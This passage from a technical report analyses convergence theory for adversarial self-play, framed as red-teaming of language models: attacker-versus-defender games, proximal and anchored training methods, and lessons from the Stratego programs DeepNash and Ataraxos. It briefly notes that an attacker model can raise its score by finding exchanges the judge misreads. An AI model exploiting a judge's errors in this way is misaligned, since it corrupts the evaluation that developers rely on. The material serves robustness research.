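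For example, when the defender stays at t = 1 and the attacker moves from s = 0.5 to s = 1, the attacker's gradient falls from 0.60 to 0.32. Monotonicity requires that it not fall. The inner product in the definition is −0.14.

The cause is saturation. The curve flattens near −1 and 1, so a player with a nearly pure strategy barely responds to its gradient. In continuous time, b changes at rate a(1 − b²)², whereas it would change at rate a if the defender adjusted b directly. A defender that complies with 99% of prompts has b = 0.98, so its strategy changes at 0.16% of the direct rate.

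### The proximal method converges anyway

Although the theorem no longer applies, the exact proximal-point method still converges in this game. The proof replaces the squared distance to equilibrium with another quantity:

H(s, t) = ½ sinh²(s) + ½ sinh²(t).

The gradient of H is perpendicular to F at every point, because both products in ⟨∇H, F⟩ equal tanh(s) tanh(t) and they enter with opposite signs. H is also convex, with curvature of at least 1 in every direction. Hence, for any two points,

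H(z) ≥ H(z') + ⟨∇H(z'), z − z'⟩ + ½‖z − z'‖².

In a proximal step, z − z' = ηF(z'), so the middle term is zero and H falls by at least half the squared length of the step. The steps therefore shrink to zero, and so does F, which is zero only at the equilibrium. For an ordinary gradient step, exchanging the two points in the same inequality shows that H rises by at least that amount, so the path spirals outward.

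With infinitely small steps, H stays constant and the players cycle forever. Their orbits are squarer than the circles of the original game. An orbit that reaches 99% compliance passes through a = b = 0.96, while the corresponding circle passes through a = b = 0.69. The players therefore spend more of each cycle near pure strategies, where they also move most slowly.

The formula for H is a special case of one in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021). The paper covers games that are convex-concave in the players' outputs, which the players control through nonlinear functions of their weights. For each output, the paper's H integrates the distance from the equilibrium value, divided by the squared slope of the function that produces that output.

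In these hidden convex-concave games, continuous-time gradient training never increases H. The same three authors proved in 2019 that if the hidden game is bilinear, like V = ab, H stays constant and training cycles. If the hidden game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other, the outputs converge to its equilibrium, provided each player's path can reach that player's equilibrium output without getting stuck where the slope is zero.

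A small quadratic penalty on the outputs supplies the missing curvature and moves the equilibrium only slightly. Penalising one player can be enough. In an example from Flokas and colleagues, a one-parameter generator tries to imitate a data source, and a one-parameter critic tries to distinguish the generator's output from the real data. Training cycles without a penalty but converges when a quadratic penalty is applied to the critic alone. Simulations with sampled data and small discrete steps gave the same result.

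These results require each output to have its own weights. The discrete argument above also requires H to be convex in the weights, as it is for tanh.

### When two answers share a weight

A small example shows what happens when a defender's answers share weights. Suppose the defender can tell a harmless request from a harmful one, and its compliance is b₁ = tanh(t + u) for the harmless request and b₂ = tanh(t − u) for the harmful one. Increasing the shared weight t raises compliance with both requests, while increasing u raises compliance with the harmless request and lowers it for the harmful one.

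If u is stuck at zero, b₁ and b₂ are equal and the expected score is ab again. The defender can tell the requests apart, but its network cannot act on the difference, so training circles just as it would if the information were hidden.

If u can move, the derivative of the expected score with respect to it is

½(1 + a)(1 − b₁²) + ½(1 − a)(1 − b₂²),

which is always positive. Training therefore keeps increasing the separation, whatever the attacker does. Even a fixed positive u helps. At a = t = 0, the expected score then curves downward in t by 2k(1 − k²), where k = tanh(u), and this curvature turns the orbit inward if the gradient steps are small enough. In this example, then, sharing causes lasting cycles only when the network has no capacity to separate the two requests. A real defender has to separate a very large number of requests with the same weights.

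### Steps measured in policy space

If the game is monotone in the outputs, the players can plan their steps there and then adjust the weights to match. D'Orazio, Vucetic and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Hidden Monotone Variational Inequalities with Surrogate Losses*, turn this idea into an algorithm. Let g(θ) be the outputs that the weights θ produce. At each round the algorithm computes F at the current outputs, takes an ordinary gradient step there to get a target, and fits the weights to the target by minimising

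½‖g(θ) − [g(θₖ) − ηF(g(θₖ))]‖².

Minimising this surrogate loss is a regression problem, which standard deep-learning optimisers handle well. Each round evaluates F only once, however many fitting steps follow. In red-teaming, that evaluation would need a new batch of conversations.

Earlier methods did something similar by rescaling the gradient. D'Orazio and colleagues show that these methods amount to one Gauss-Newton step on the surrogate loss. In the tanh game, that step is s' = s − ηb/(1 − a²). To first order it changes a by −ηb, as in the original game, which removes the effect of saturation.

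Their convergence theorem has four conditions:

- F is strongly monotone in the outputs with constant μ, and Lipschitz with constant L.
- The set of outputs the network can produce is convex, apart from points on its edge.
- The solution lies in the interior of that set.
- Each round of fitting leaves less than a share (μ/L)² of the surrogate loss that it could have removed, and η is small enough.

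The distance to the solution, measured in outputs, then shrinks geometrically. Rockafellar's theorem requires the errors to have a finite sum, but here the fitting error can be proportional to the remaining distance, so a finite sum doesn't have to be arranged in advance.

The last condition is specific to games. When a single learner minimises a smooth loss, removing any fixed share of each surrogate loss is enough for convergence. D'Orazio and colleagues show that this is not enough for two players, using the game V = ½x² + xy − ½y², where x minimises and y maximises. Here μ = 1 and L = √2, so the theorem covers any fit that leaves less than half of the surrogate loss. Updates that follow only the xy term leave exactly half in every round, and they diverge for every η.

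This theorem requires strong monotonicity, which the single-turn red-teaming game lacks without an added penalty because it is bilinear in probabilities. An alternative is to fit the weights to the policy-space proximal point instead of to a gradient step. Rockafellar's theorem would then apply to the outputs if the fitting errors had a finite sum. However, finding the proximal point means solving the penalised game first, which takes many evaluations of F.

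The need for convexity is a second obstacle. Convexity holds for linear models and for networks large enough to fit any targets. A language model can often fit any answers to one batch of prompts, but it cannot set its answers to every possible prompt independently, and the attacker can choose any prompt. The same gap between policies and weights limits convergence proofs for language models trained on preferences.

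### Weaker conditions than monotonicity

Without hidden structure, one can ask how much monotonicity the original proof really uses. It compares each new point z' only with a solution z⋆, never with other points. So the proximal method still moves no farther from z⋆ if

⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every z.

The Minty condition requires ⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ ≥ 0 for every z. It allows F to be non-monotone, as long as −F never points away from z⋆. The tanh game also fails this weaker condition, since the inner product is −0.11 at s = 1 and t = 0.5.

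Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, relax the condition further. Their weak Minty condition allows a violation in proportion to the squared size of F:

⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩ ≥ −(ν/2)‖F(z)‖² for every z.

Putting this into the identity behind the original proof gives, for an exact proximal step,

‖z' − z⋆‖² ≤ ‖z − z⋆‖² − η(η − ν)‖F(z')‖².

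The distance still shrinks if η is larger than ν. A longer step lets the method tolerate more non-monotonicity, because the damping grows with η² while the harm grows only with η.

Extragradient cannot use arbitrarily long steps, because a long step makes the trial point a poor approximation of the landing point. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore need ν to be below 1/(4L). Their variant, EG+, makes the trial step twice as long as the real one. They prove that the smallest F among the first k trial points shrinks like 1/√k. This guarantee covers only the best iterate, so a developer would have to measure F throughout training to identify that checkpoint. They also prove that F tends to zero at the trial points, so in a game with a single solution the last iterate converges too, but they state no rate for this.

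The condition only has to hold within twice the starting distance from the solution, so it is useful in the tanh game even though no single ν works for all s and t. The violation grows without limit relative to ‖F‖² as both strategies become pure. But since L = 1 and a ν of about 0.13 is enough within 0.6 of the equilibrium, EG+ converges from any start within 0.3 of it.

The original theorem assumes that the players' variables have no bounds. *Accelerated Algorithms for Constrained Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization and Comonotone Inclusion* (2022) describes an extension, CEG+, that achieves the same rate when the variables have bounds.

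### When coupling replaces convexity

The Minty conditions assume that one solution attracts training from everywhere in the region they cover, so they cannot describe a game with several local solutions or one in which training cycles. Grimmer and colleagues analyse the proximal method without that assumption and find that its behaviour depends on how strongly the players affect each other. Their η is the penalty weight, the inverse of the step size η used here, so the formulas below are converted to this report's notation.

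Their main tool is the saddle envelope, which assigns to each point the value of the penalised game that starts there:

E(s, t) = min over u, max over v, of V(u, v) + (1/2η)‖u − s‖² − (1/2η)‖v − t‖².

The gradient of E at a point equals the gradient of V at the point that the proximal step reaches from there. A proximal step on V is therefore an ordinary gradient step of size η on E. The two functions have the same stationary points. If E is strongly convex-concave, the theory of gradient steps applies to it even when V is neither convex nor concave.

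Write Vₛₛ, Vₛₜ and Vₜₜ for the second derivatives of V. With one weight per player, E is convex in s and concave in t if, at every point,

Vₛₛ + Vₛₜ²/(1/η − Vₜₜ) ≥ α and −Vₜₜ + Vₛₜ²/(1/η + Vₛₛ) ≥ α

for some α ≥ 0. With many weights, the same expressions become matrices. Grimmer and colleagues call this α-interaction dominance. The first term in each expression is the player's own curvature, which may be negative. The second comes from the opponent's reaction within the proximal step. If the attacker moves in a direction where its loss bends downward, the defender adjusts and takes back part of the gain, which bends the loss upward again.

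The formulas hold only when 1/η exceeds w, the size of the most negative curvature in either player's own loss. Under this condition, they give three regimes.

**Strong coupling.** If α is positive everywhere, the game has a single stationary point. The method converges to it geometrically from any start if each step is damped enough, meaning it moves only a fraction λ of the way to the proximal point. For example, if α = w and η = 1/(2w), then λ = 1/3 reduces the squared distance to the stationary point by at least a ninth per step. If only one player's condition holds, a version with separate damping for each player still finds a point with gradient below ε in about 1/ε² steps, provided that player's weights stay bounded.

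Under **weak coupling**, the game nearly splits into two separate optimisation problems. The method converges to a nearby stationary point if each player starts from a local optimum against a fixed opponent. In red-teaming, this would mean first training each model against a frozen copy of the other.

**Moderate coupling.** The method may converge, cycle or diverge.

The game V = −½x² + 2xy + ½y², where x minimises, y maximises and η = 1/3, illustrates the role of damping. Here α = 1, so the coupling is strong enough for damping to work. A full proximal step increases the distance from the solution by 6%, while a half step reduces it by 5%. The method converges exactly when λ is below 0.8. In this family of games, no amount of damping makes the method converge if α is zero or negative, so the condition α > 0 cannot be weakened in general.

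However, dominance is not necessary for convergence in every game. In the tanh game with η = 0.5, dominance holds around the equilibrium but fails along the line a = b once both exceed about 0.37. The exact proximal method still converges from those points, by the argument with H.

### The polynomial example

Grimmer and colleagues illustrate the regimes with one number for each player:

V(x, y) = f(x) + Axy − f(y), where f(x) = (x + 3)(x + 1)(x − 1)(x − 3).

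The function f has two valleys, near −2.2 and 2.2, with a hill between them at 0. The constant A sets the coupling. The proximal method used η = 0.025 and no damping. The two methods compared with it, extragradient and gradient steps in which the players take turns, used much shorter steps, which shrank as A grew.

| Coupling A | Proximal point | Extragradient | Alternating gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
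| 1 | One of four nearby stationary points | Local convergence | Local convergence |
| 10 | Cycle | Cycle | Cycle |
| 100 | Single stationary point | Cycle | Cycle |
| 1000 | Single stationary point | Single stationary point | Cycle |

The local behaviour at the origin, where the single stationary point lies, explains most of the table. A proximal step multiplies a small distance from the origin by

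1/√((1 − 20η)² + (ηA)²).

At A = 10 the factor is 1.79, so the origin repels. At A = 100 it is 0.39, so the origin attracts. Extragradient at A = 100 multiplies the distance to the origin by 1.02, because its step is only 0.0018, but at A = 1000 the factor is 0.93 and it converges. The two methods can behave differently in the same game, even though extragradient approximates the proximal method when steps are short.

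The example also shows that weights can converge to a highly exploitable point. The proximal method converges to the origin, which is a local maximum of each player's own loss. If y stays at 0, moving x to either valley lowers V from 0 to −25, and if x stays at 0, moving y can raise V to 25. The exploitability of the origin is therefore 50. The coupling can hold both players there because neither would keep its full gain once the other responded. But a developer ships a fixed defender, so an attacker that trains against it can keep the full gain.

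### Cycles that attract every method

As η approaches zero, the coupling terms in the dominance conditions vanish, leaving only the requirement that V itself be convex-concave. With very short steps, the proximal method loses its advantage and follows the same continuous path as gradient training.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) prove in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* that gradient, proximal, extragradient and optimistic methods all eventually follow the continuous path if their step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate. The result also covers the versions in which players take turns. If the path has an attracting cycle, any of these methods that starts near the cycle converges to it with high probability, even when the cycle contains no stationary point.

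Such cycles appear in games that are almost bilinear. Their first example is

V = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴),

where x minimises, y maximises and ε is small. For small ε, the continuous path settles on a cycle close to a circle of radius 1.15 around the origin. Extragradient solves the game with ε = 0 but gets trapped on this cycle at ε = 0.01.

The exact proximal method can get trapped only when its steps are short. This game satisfies the weak Minty condition at the origin with ν = 2ε, so by the inequality above, the method converges to the origin from any start if its step is fixed and longer than 2ε. A schedule that shrinks the step below ε loses this guarantee. But Hsieh and colleagues assume shrinking steps because training with noisy gradients usually needs them to settle, which conflicts with the need for long steps to avoid the trap. The origin is also not quite an equilibrium, because y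 can gain ε/4 by moving to 1 or −1.

The second example has a stable solution near x = 0.08, y = 0.4, with two cycles around it. The inner cycle repels, so a training run that starts outside it misses the solution and moves towards the outer cycle. Averaging the iterates over time does not reliably fix this, because the average can settle at a point that is not stationary. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam failed to solve either example.

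### No efficient method works for every game

Complexity theory makes it unlikely that a cleverer algorithm could escape all such traps. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) shows that a smooth game on a bounded set may have no equilibrium. For example, suppose one player chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the other chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The first player does best by matching y and the second by moving away from x, so at least one of them always has a reason to change. The paper also shows that deciding whether a given game has even an approximate equilibrium is NP-hard.

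They then set a weaker goal, a local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. Local equilibria always exist when the permitted moves are small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game. They also prove, without relying on any unproven assumption, that methods that can only query V and its gradient may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Minimising a single smooth function to the same local standard takes a number of queries proportional to L/ε, where ε is the error allowed.

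This proof uses games in which one player's choice restricts what the other may choose, so it doesn't cover red-teaming, where an attacker's weights place no restriction on a defender's. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when each variable ranges independently from 0 to 1. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, no algorithm finds approximate local equilibria of all such games in time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/ε.

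They relate this hardness to cycling. Gradient descent on a single loss steadily lowers that loss, which makes the search easier. Their result indicates that two-player gradient training has no steadily falling quantity in general. The function H fell steadily under the proximal method in the tanh game, but only because of the game's hidden structure.

Both hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a convergence guarantee that covers every smooth game in network weights, but do not show that red-teaming games are among the hard ones.

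### What to measure in a language model

Finding out which of these cases describes a real attacker and defender requires measurement. Hsieh and colleagues said that whether attracting cycles occur in large-scale training was an open question, and none of the papers above measures the relevant quantities in a language model. A developer could estimate several of these quantities from saved checkpoints. In the table, z and z' are checkpoints that each contain both players' weights.

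| Quantity | How to estimate it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ | Large-batch gradients for both players at two checkpoints | A clearly negative value rules out monotonicity |
| −2⟨F(z), z − z⋆⟩/‖F(z)‖², with the final checkpoint as z⋆ | Gradients along the run, with independent batches for the two factors of ‖F‖² | The smallest ν the weak Minty condition could have, for comparison with the step size |
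| Each player's most negative curvature, and the coupling in those directions | Products of the second-derivative matrix with chosen vectors | Whether interaction dominance can hold near a checkpoint |
| Gap between target and actual answer probabilities after an update | Compare probabilities before and after, on prompts inside and outside the batch | Whether training in weights follows a policy-space step |
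| Success of old attackers against newer defenders | Play saved checkpoints against each other | Whether old weaknesses reopen |

The first two tests can refute a condition but cannot establish it, because the conditions apply to a whole region and a training run covers only a small part of it. The final checkpoint also may not be a solution. The third test is the most demanding, since second derivatives of an expected score are noisy when estimated from sampled conversations.

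The third test also needs an adjustment for neural networks. In the two-unit network from the discussion of weight averaging, doubling a hidden unit's input weight and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged. The attention layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow similar changes. A continuous family of equivalent weights therefore passes through any useful stationary point. V is constant along this family, so neither a player's own curvature nor the coupling can give a positive α in that direction.

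As written, the theorem for strong coupling therefore cannot apply to such a network, either globally or in a small region around the solution, because it guarantees a single stationary point. A useful version would have to disregard weight changes that don't affect the models' outputs, and measure convergence by those outputs.

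## Stratego: a moving anchor in a game of many moves

An attacker can spread an attack over several messages and choose each message after reading the previous answer. Red-teaming then becomes a game of many moves, and monotonicity can fail even when the policies are tabular rather than neural networks.

Suppose an attack needs two messages. The attacker sends the first with probability p₁ and, having sent it, follows up with probability p₂. If both arrive, the defender gives the harmful answer with probability q. With a judge that scores failures 0 and everything else 1, the expected score is

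V = 1 − p₁p₂q.

With q fixed, an attacker that never attacks (p₁ = p₂ = 0) gives V = 1, and one that always attacks (p₁ = p₂ = 1) gives V = 1 − q. If V were convex in the attacker's probabilities, its value at the midpoint, p₁ = p₂ = ½, would be at most the average of these two values, 1 − q/2. The value there is 1 − q/4, so V is not convex. For these two attackers, the inner product in the definition of monotonicity is −2q.

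A change of variables fixes this. Let x₁ = p₁ be the probability that the attacker sends the first message, and x₂ = p₁p₂ the probability that it carries out the whole sequence. Then V = 1 − x₂q, which is linear in each player's variables, and the constraints 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 describe a convex set. The point halfway between the two attackers is now x₁ = x₂ = ½, an attacker that carries out the whole sequence in half of its conversations, which gives V = 1 − q/2.

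Game theorists call this the sequence form. It works for any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves in which the players remember what they have seen and done. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) proves that the game operator is monotone in these variables, and strongly monotone when each player's objective includes a suitable entropy penalty.

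The sequence form needs a variable for every sequence of moves, which rules it out for text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ pairs of a message and an equally long answer. A language model instead sets a probability for each next token given the text so far, so the probability of even a single message is a product of its tokens' probabilities.

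### Games with a visible state

Theorists have studied the same difficulty in Markov games, where both players see the current state, act, collect a reward and move to a new state. A conversation is a Markov game if the transcript is the state and neither side hides anything.

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) showed that a Markov game can fail the Minty condition, a weaker substitute for monotonicity. Such a game falls outside a class of problems that researchers have been able to solve in polynomial time since the 1970s, according to *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025).

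Their counterexample has one state and two actions per player. In red-teaming terms, the attacker either prolongs the conversation, which then ends after the round with probability ½, or ends it at once. One choice of payoffs that fits their conditions gives these scores per round:

| | Defender's first action | Defender's second action |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker prolongs | −1 | ¼ |
| Attacker ends | −¼ | 0 |

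V is the expected score per round divided by the probability that the round is the last, and this division destroys convexity. At the only equilibrium, the attacker ends the conversation and the defender plays its second action. At the opposite corner, the attacker always prolongs the conversation and the defender always plays its first action. There, the defender's gradient pulls towards the equilibrium with strength 2.5, but the attacker's pulls away with strength 3.5 because each extra round earns the attacker another point, so the inner product in the Minty condition is 2.5 − 3.5 = −1.

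In experiments, extragradient still converged from that corner. It also converged, more slowly and with oscillations, in a randomly generated game where the condition failed arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues left a proof as an open problem. They did prove a result for gradient training in which one player learns much more slowly than the other, so that the fast player stays close to a best response. The slow player's policies are then nearly optimal on average over the run, but the last policy has no such guarantee.

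In these games, if play reaches every state often enough, a player that cannot improve by making a small change to its strategy cannot improve by making a large one either. A point where training stops is therefore a true equilibrium, unlike the highly exploitable stopping point in the polynomial example.

Last-iterate proofs exist for narrower settings. Daskalakis and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Lee and co-authors showing that the optimistic gradient method converges geometrically when the game has a fixed length, the players know its rules and they see exact gradients, though the rate can be arbitrarily slow. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (2023) replaces the Minty condition with a more general one to study games where a single player controls how the state changes. Such games include the counterexample above, where only the attacker's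 action affects whether play continues, but not conversations, where both sides add to the transcript.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and learns the rank of an enemy piece only when two pieces fight. Each player tries to capture the opponent's flag, which can take hundreds of moves. Good play requires randomising because the ranks are hidden, just as the user's intent is hidden in the comply-or-refuse game.

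The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, far too many for the sequence form. DeepMind's program DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) present in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, uses a neural network that learns only from self-play. Its algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics or R-NaD, repeats three steps:

1. Choose an anchor policy for each player. Whenever a player makes a move, subtract τ · log(π/π_anchor) from its reward and add the same amount to the opponent's, where π and π_anchor are the probabilities that the current policy and the anchor give to that move. The modified game is still zero-sum.
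2. Train both players until they settle at the solution of the modified game.
3. Make that solution the new anchor.

In a game with one move per player, the expected penalty is a KL divergence, and the second step solves

min over a, max over d, of V(a, d) + τ KL(a‖a_old) − τ KL(d‖d_old).

This is the proximal-point step with KL divergence in place of squared distance, and the weight τ corresponds to 1/η. The earlier convergence proof relied on squared distance, but a parallel argument works here. Let π be the pair of anchors, π' the solution of the modified game and π⋆ an equilibrium of the original one, with KL summed over both players. At π', each player's gradient balances its penalty, so F(π') equals −τ log(π'/π) plus a constant for each player. The constants drop out because probabilities sum to one, which leaves

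KL(π⋆‖π') = KL(π⋆‖π) − KL(π'‖π) − (1/τ)⟨F(π'), π' − π⋆⟩.

Monotonicity makes the last inner product non-negative. Each change of anchor therefore reduces the divergence from equilibrium by at least KL(π'‖π), which matches the earlier bound for squared distance.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method on matching pennies, the comply-or-refuse game. Both anchors start with 99.9% probability on the first action, so the defender almost always complies and the attacker almost always sends harmless requests. With τ = 0.2, the first modified game settles at 90% compliance and 26% harmless requests. If we continue the calculation, exploitability falls from 2.00 to 1.27, then 0.28, then 0.05 over three changes of anchor. Near the equilibrium, each further change divides the remaining distance to it by about five.

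In the theory, the second step uses replicator dynamics, which raise an action's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. These dynamics circle forever in the original matching-pennies game. In the modified game, the divergence from its solution shrinks over time t at least as fast as e^(−τt).

### What was proved

The theory behind DeepNash comes from an earlier paper, *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* by Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020). The paper defines a game as monotone if its values under different pairs of policies satisfy an inequality. For two players, this inequality means that the game operator is monotone in the sequence form, so every two-player zero-sum game qualifies.

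They prove that the sequence of anchors converges to an equilibrium if every equilibrium of the game is interior, meaning that it gives every action a positive probability. They conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. Stratego almost certainly violates the condition, since the DeepNash team presumes that exact equilibrium play would give clear blunders zero probability. Red-teaming would violate it too whenever some answer is so bad that an equilibrium defender never gives it.

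The theorem's penalty also differs from DeepNash's. In a game of many moves, the expected penalty for a decision depends on the probability that play reaches it, which depends on both players. The theorem divides the penalty by the opponent's contribution to that probability, so each player's total penalty depends only on its own policy, as in a proximal step in sequence form. In long games that contribution becomes tiny, and dividing by it would make sampled rewards extremely noisy.

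DeepNash omits the division. For this version, the 2020 paper proves only that the second step converges. The proven rate is multiplied by a lower bound on the opponent's contribution over all decisions, and in a game with hundreds of moves this rate is practically zero. The proof also assumes continuous time and exact rewards.

DeepNash trains a network on sampled games and changes the anchor on a schedule, without checking whether the players have settled. The first hundred or so anchors each lasted 10,000 learning steps and later ones lasted 100,000, within a limit of 7.21 million steps. The change to each new anchor was gradual. The team describes convergence at this scale as an empirical finding. They did not measure exploitability, because finding a best response in Stratego is computationally infeasible.

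### How well DeepNash played

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing Stratego programs. On the online platform Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and reached third place in both the 2022 and the all-time rankings.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount the second result. Most players had left Gravon by then, and its final 2022 ranking lists only 25 players. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

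Even in its strongest form, the network still had a small chance of making serious mistakes, because softmax never gives a legal move a probability of exactly zero. An opponent could exploit this by making harmless waiting moves until DeepNash blundered. The team therefore removed moves with a probability below 3%, in a final stage of training and again during play. A language model has the same weakness. If a defender has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a harmful answer on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts.

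### One loop instead of two

R-NaD has an inner loop that solves a modified game and an outer loop that moves the anchor. Magnetic mirror descent, the method that Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues introduced in 2022, merges the two penalties into one update. Let Q list the expected reward of each action against the opponent's current policy. Each player then moves to the policy π that maximises

⟨Q, π⟩ − τ KL(π‖anchor) − (1/η) KL(π‖πₜ),

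where πₜ is its current policy. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the anchor, tilted towards actions with high rewards. Unlike a proximal step, the update uses the opponent's present policy, so the players have no inner game to solve.

With a fixed anchor, the last iterate converges to the solution of the anchored game. If η is at most τ/L², where L is the Lipschitz constant of F, each step divides the upper bound on the divergence from that solution by 1 + ητ. The theorem covers one-move games and the sequence form. For policies that set probabilities separately at each decision, as a network does, convergence has been observed but not proved.

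A smaller anchor weight τ brings the solution closer to the true equilibrium but slows training. In the comply-or-refuse game, L is 1, so τ = 0.2 allows η = 0.2, and each step reduces the bound by about 4%. With τ = 0.02, each step reduces it by only 0.04%, so training needs about a hundred times as many steps. A moving anchor avoids this trade-off because its weight can stay large.

Sokota and colleagues tested two ways to reach the original equilibrium: making the anchor slowly follow the current policy, and gradually reducing the anchor's weight. In small benchmark games, both kept reducing the exploitability of the last iterate, about as well as a standard method that stores a table of every decision. Neither had a proof of convergence, and *NashDreamer* (2026), which compares their method with R-NaD, still reports no known proof.

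Magnetic mirror descent was also tested with neural networks in two small board games. To estimate exploitability, each trained policy was frozen and a new opponent was trained against it for 10 million steps. The policies trained with magnetic mirror descent became less exploitable as training went on, while those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not reliably do so. A developer could run the same test by training a new attacker against a frozen defender.

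### A fixed anchor that fades

Ataraxos, the strongest Stratego program and the subject of the 2025 paper that criticised DeepNash's evaluation, keeps its main anchor fixed. It penalises its move network for deviating from a policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty's weight and the learning rate both decrease over training. A second penalty keeps each update close to the policy that generated the training games, much like the last term in magnetic mirror descent.

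Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The match resembled red-teaming of a frozen defender because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and earned a bonus for each win. The result is better evidence of robustness than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but one person's failure to find a weakness does not put an upper limit on exploitability.

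Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 and took about 160 million games, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million and 5.5 billion games for DeepNash. The two programs differ in much more than their anchors, since Ataraxos has a different network and searches ahead before each move. Sokota and colleagues asked for a direct match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The comparison therefore shows that superhuman Stratego doesn't require a moving anchor, but not which kind of anchor is better.

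The program stayed weak if the penalty faded too slowly. If it faded too fast, the program improved quickly at first, then lost its variety of play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Training without an elaborate anchor can also produce strong play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play in another game with hidden information, and the resulting program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

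Both teams kept a running average of the network's weights that favoured recent checkpoints. The averaged network was consistently stronger than the latest one in Generals.io and at least as strong in Stratego, where its performance varied less between training runs. DeepNash also took its anchors from such an average. The average combines mostly recent checkpoints from the same run, so their weights are likely to be close enough together for averaging to work.

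### An anchor that moves at every step

An anchor can also move continuously. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) uses the running average of the player's own past policies as the anchor. In matrix games, each update takes an optimistic step and then mixes the result with this average, giving the average a constant weight β.

Savcı proves that, for small steps, the last iterate converges from starting points close enough to an interior equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the newest policy has a constant weight in the average, but the matrix-game algorithm gives it a shrinking weight of 1/(t+1). Convergence from any starting point is a conjecture for small β, and the paper reports that it fails for large β. When β is large in larger games, the policy and its average converge to each other too early, and exploitability stops falling at about 0.1. The same optimistic method without an anchor reached about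 10⁻⁷ in those games.

An anchor that stays fixed for K steps and then jumps to the current policy is K/2 steps out of date on average, but K steps out of date just before it jumps. An anchor updated as a running average with a constant rate has a steady lag. In Savcı's deep-learning experiments, training collapsed into an exploitable policy when the largest lag was too long. At the same average lag of 100 steps, 10 of 40 runs collapsed with the jumping anchor and none did with the running average.

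This evidence comes from one author's small-scale experiments. Over the full range of settings, the two methods' collapse rates were statistically indistinguishable, and with the best tuning the methods tied. Shortening the interval between jumps also removed most of the difference. The results give a reason to check how old an anchor is, but little reason to prefer one kind of moving anchor to another.

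### From Stratego to red-teaming

Stratego and multi-turn red-teaming both involve long games, hidden information and far too many possible sequences to list. Stratego is easier partly because its rules determine who won, so a policy can raise its score only by playing better. In red-teaming, the attacker can also raise its score by finding exchanges that the judge misreads.

If the judge's score were always within δ of the correct one, an equilibrium of the judged game would have a true exploitability of at most 2δ. But δ must be at least as large as the judge's worst error on any exchange, and self-play rewards the attacker for finding such errors. The guarantee can therefore be poor even if the judge is accurate on average.

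At each decision, DeepNash chooses a legal square from at most 100, whereas an attacker can write any text, so training samples a much smaller share of its options. Stratego is also zero-sum, but a developer may give the attacker and defender separate rewards, for example for fluent prompts or helpful answers. Unless these extra rewards sum to zero, the proof that the game is monotone in sequence form no longer applies.

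Finally, DeepNash and Ataraxos learned from scratch, so they had no earlier abilities to protect. A language model starts self-play with skills that the judge may not measure, and a fixed anchor near the starting model helps preserve them. A moving anchor protects them less, because many small shifts can add up to a large change from the starting model.

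## Preference games: proximal-point training of language models

Proximal-point methods entered language-model training through preference games, in which neither player attacks. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a judge picks the better answer. The prompt x comes from a fixed distribution ρ that neither player controls. The judge prefers answer y to answer y' with probability P(y ≻ y'|x). Averaging this probability over prompts and answers gives P(π ≻ π'), the win rate of policy π against policy π'. One player tries to maximise the win rate and the other tries to minimise it.

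Both players choose from the same answers, and swapping the players turns a win rate of w into 1 − w. The game is therefore symmetric and has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy π⋆. That policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. The suboptimality of a policy π is ½ minus its win rate against the opponent that beats it most often. This is half the exploitability of the pair in which both players use π.

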